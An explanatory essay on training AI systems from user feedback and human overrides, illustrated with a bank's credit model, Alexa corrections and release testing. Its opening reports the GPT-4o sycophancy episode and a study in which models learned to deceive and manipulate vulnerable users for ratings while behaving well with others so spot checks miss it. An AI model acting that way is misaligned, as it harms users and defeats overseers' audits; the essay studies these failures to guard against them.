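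On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to ChatGPT's memory, together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

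Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the users' response and released the update. Three days later, OpenAI began to restore the earlier version.

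The A/B test had a proper comparison group but partly measured the wrong thing. OpenAI judges such tests partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter users would pass.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already produced a more extreme version of the problem with simulated users. Their models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Spot checks could miss this, because someone who read 100 random conversations from such a system would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The study doesn't show how often this would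 happen with real customers.

A credit model could favour some customers in a similar way without any conversation. If the bank trained it to reduce complaints, it might learn to approve the kinds of people who complain and refuse those who don't.

### When the model chooses its own training data

Suppose the bank's model puts the risk of default for a group of tradespeople at 14 per cent when it is really 8 per cent. The cut-off is 10 per cent, so the model recommends refusing them all. If officers agree, nobody finds out that only 8 per cent would have defaulted, and next year's training data contain nothing to correct the mistake.

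Overrides can break this loop. If officers lend to 500 of these tradespeople anyway, about 40 will default at a risk of 8 per cent and about 70 at 14 per cent, a clear difference. With only 50 loans, the expected defaults would be about four and seven, a gap that chance could easily explain.

In *Error in the Loop*, Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025) accept that most overrides are errors, but argue that even a mistaken override of a refusal is valuable because the organisation sees an outcome it would otherwise have missed. Overriding a grant removes an outcome it would have seen. They simulated overrides of refusals with data on parole, credit and law-school admissions, and in all three the new data became significantly more useful for prediction. They propose allowing people to override only refusals, which is also where the demand for human review is strongest.

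Under the proposal, an officer who knew that an applicant's main client had gone bankrupt could no longer stop the loan, and a mistaken release on parole can harm someone. Real overrides, however, may produce misleading data. If officers lend only to tradespeople with signed contracts, and the log has no field for contracts, the retrained model will rate tradespeople in general as safe. Loans to randomly chosen applicants would therefore be better training data than loans chosen by a shrewd officer.

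The bank could itself lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it gained €1,000 on each loan repaid and lost €9,000 on each default, 500 such loans would lose about €200,000 at the model's predicted default rate of 14 per cent, but earn about €100,000 if the true rate were 8 per cent. A bank might accept that possible loss, but a parole board could hardly release prisoners at random to improve its data.

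A successful correction can also make later data misleading. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alexa learns to replace the misheard request "play theme" with "play team by Lorde". Customers then get the right song, so the log records "play theme" as a success. If the system doesn't account for its own replacement, it treats the request as needing no correction and drops the fix. The failures return, the system relearns the fix, and the cycle repeats.

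Treating the replacement as part of the customer's own request causes the opposite error. Suppose the system wrongly changes "play la da dee", which worked, to "play lady". Customers then have to repeat themselves, which makes the original request look faulty, so the system may never drop the bad replacement. To avoid this, Ponnusamy and colleagues recorded replacements separately and compared how well each request worked with and without its replacement. This improved a combined measure of precision and recall by 27 per cent and reduced failures by up to 31 per cent.

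A bank that trains a model on final decisions has a similar problem. In most of those decisions, officers accepted the model's recommendation, so the model would mostly be learning from its own output. If officers kept rejecting a good recommendation, as clinicians did with the correct heart-failure recommendation, the model could also stop making it, leaving no later evidence of the mistake.

### Designing recommendations around how people respond

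A developer can use the log to learn when a model's advice improves reviewers' decisions, instead of training the model to agree with them. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, point out that developers usually build an algorithm as if people will follow it. They cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and the two together, in which people with an algorithm's help did best in only 16.

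They split the value of a set of recommendations into the result if people followed every one, plus the gain or loss when people depart from them. The algorithm may also withhold a recommendation. Suppose the bank finds 30 van loans on which the officers' own view differs from the model's, and the officers are right about 20 of them. If seeing the recommendations leads the officers to switch in a random half of these cases, they will on average correct 5 mistakes but abandon 10 right answers. The model should therefore make no recommendation on van loans like these. If the model were right about 20 of the 30, showing its recommendations would correct 10 mistakes and cause 5.

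McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hiring decisions in an imaginary company. The researchers randomly varied the algorithm that advised participants. Participants did best with an algorithm designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure. With its help, they outperformed both people without help and the best algorithm working alone. The task was artificial, so a bank would need its own trial before relying on the result.

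This approach needs different data from an ordinary override log. To find out where officers make mistakes on their own, the bank needs decisions they made without seeing a recommendation. It could withhold the recommendation in a random sample of cases, which would also show how much recommendations change officers' decisions.

*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to driver assistance. Its algorithm learns from logs of what drivers did after each recommendation, with random noise added to protect privacy. It then picks the recommendation that leads to the best driving, which may differ from the ideal action for the driver to take. In tests with simulated drivers, it did better than a system built on the assumption that everyone would comply.

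The weakness is that people may change how they respond. Ma and colleagues assume that drivers reacted in the same way throughout the log. If a bank's model exaggerated the risk of some loans because officers tend to discount its warnings, the officers might notice and discount them further.

### Checks before release

Training on overrides can make a model look better on the cases that officers disputed and worse on the much larger number they accepted. Suppose the bank retrains Model A, which made 1,000 errors in 10,000 recommendations, on its officers' 980 overrides, with this result:

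| Cases | Number | Effect of retraining | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, overridden | 800 | Fixes 500 | −500 |
| Right, overridden | 180 | Copies the officer's mistake in 120 | +120 |
| Wrong, accepted | 200 | No change | 0 |
| Right, accepted | 8,820 | Spoils 5 per cent | +441 |

The new version agrees with the officers in 620 of the 980 cases they overrode, while the old one agreed in none. But the new version makes 1,061 errors, up from 1,000. To detect this increase, the bank should run both versions on cases that nobody overrode. Experts then need to judge only the cases where the versions differ, though the bank still needs an audit sample to find errors that both versions make.

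The bank should also keep some outcomes out of the training data to test the model. If it picks rows at random, the same customer may appear in both the training and test data, and the model may do well by recognising a familiar case. Shi and colleagues tested their chatbots only on conversations with users who did not appear in the training data. A bank can do the same with borrowers, using the most recent loans whose outcomes it knows. These outcomes still cover only applicants who got a loan.

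A staged release avoids that last problem. The bank uses the new version for a random share of new applicants and the old one for the rest, then compares profit per applicant. A refused applicant brings in nothing, whether or not they would have repaid, so no outcome is missing. Default rates alone would be misleading, because a version that refused nearly everyone would have hardly any defaults.

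A small improvement takes a large test to confirm. Suppose 10 per cent of a chatbot's conversations contain a dissatisfied message, and a new version lowers that rate by 3.13 per cent, to about 9.7 per cent. A developer would need roughly 140,000 conversations in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual significance threshold. With 10,000 in each group, the rate would have to fall to about 8.8 per cent for the same chance of detecting it. Cursor can run the larger test quickly, but a bank might need years.

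The measure of success also has to differ from the signal used in training, as the ChatGPT update showed. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence of the problems is its testers' judgement.
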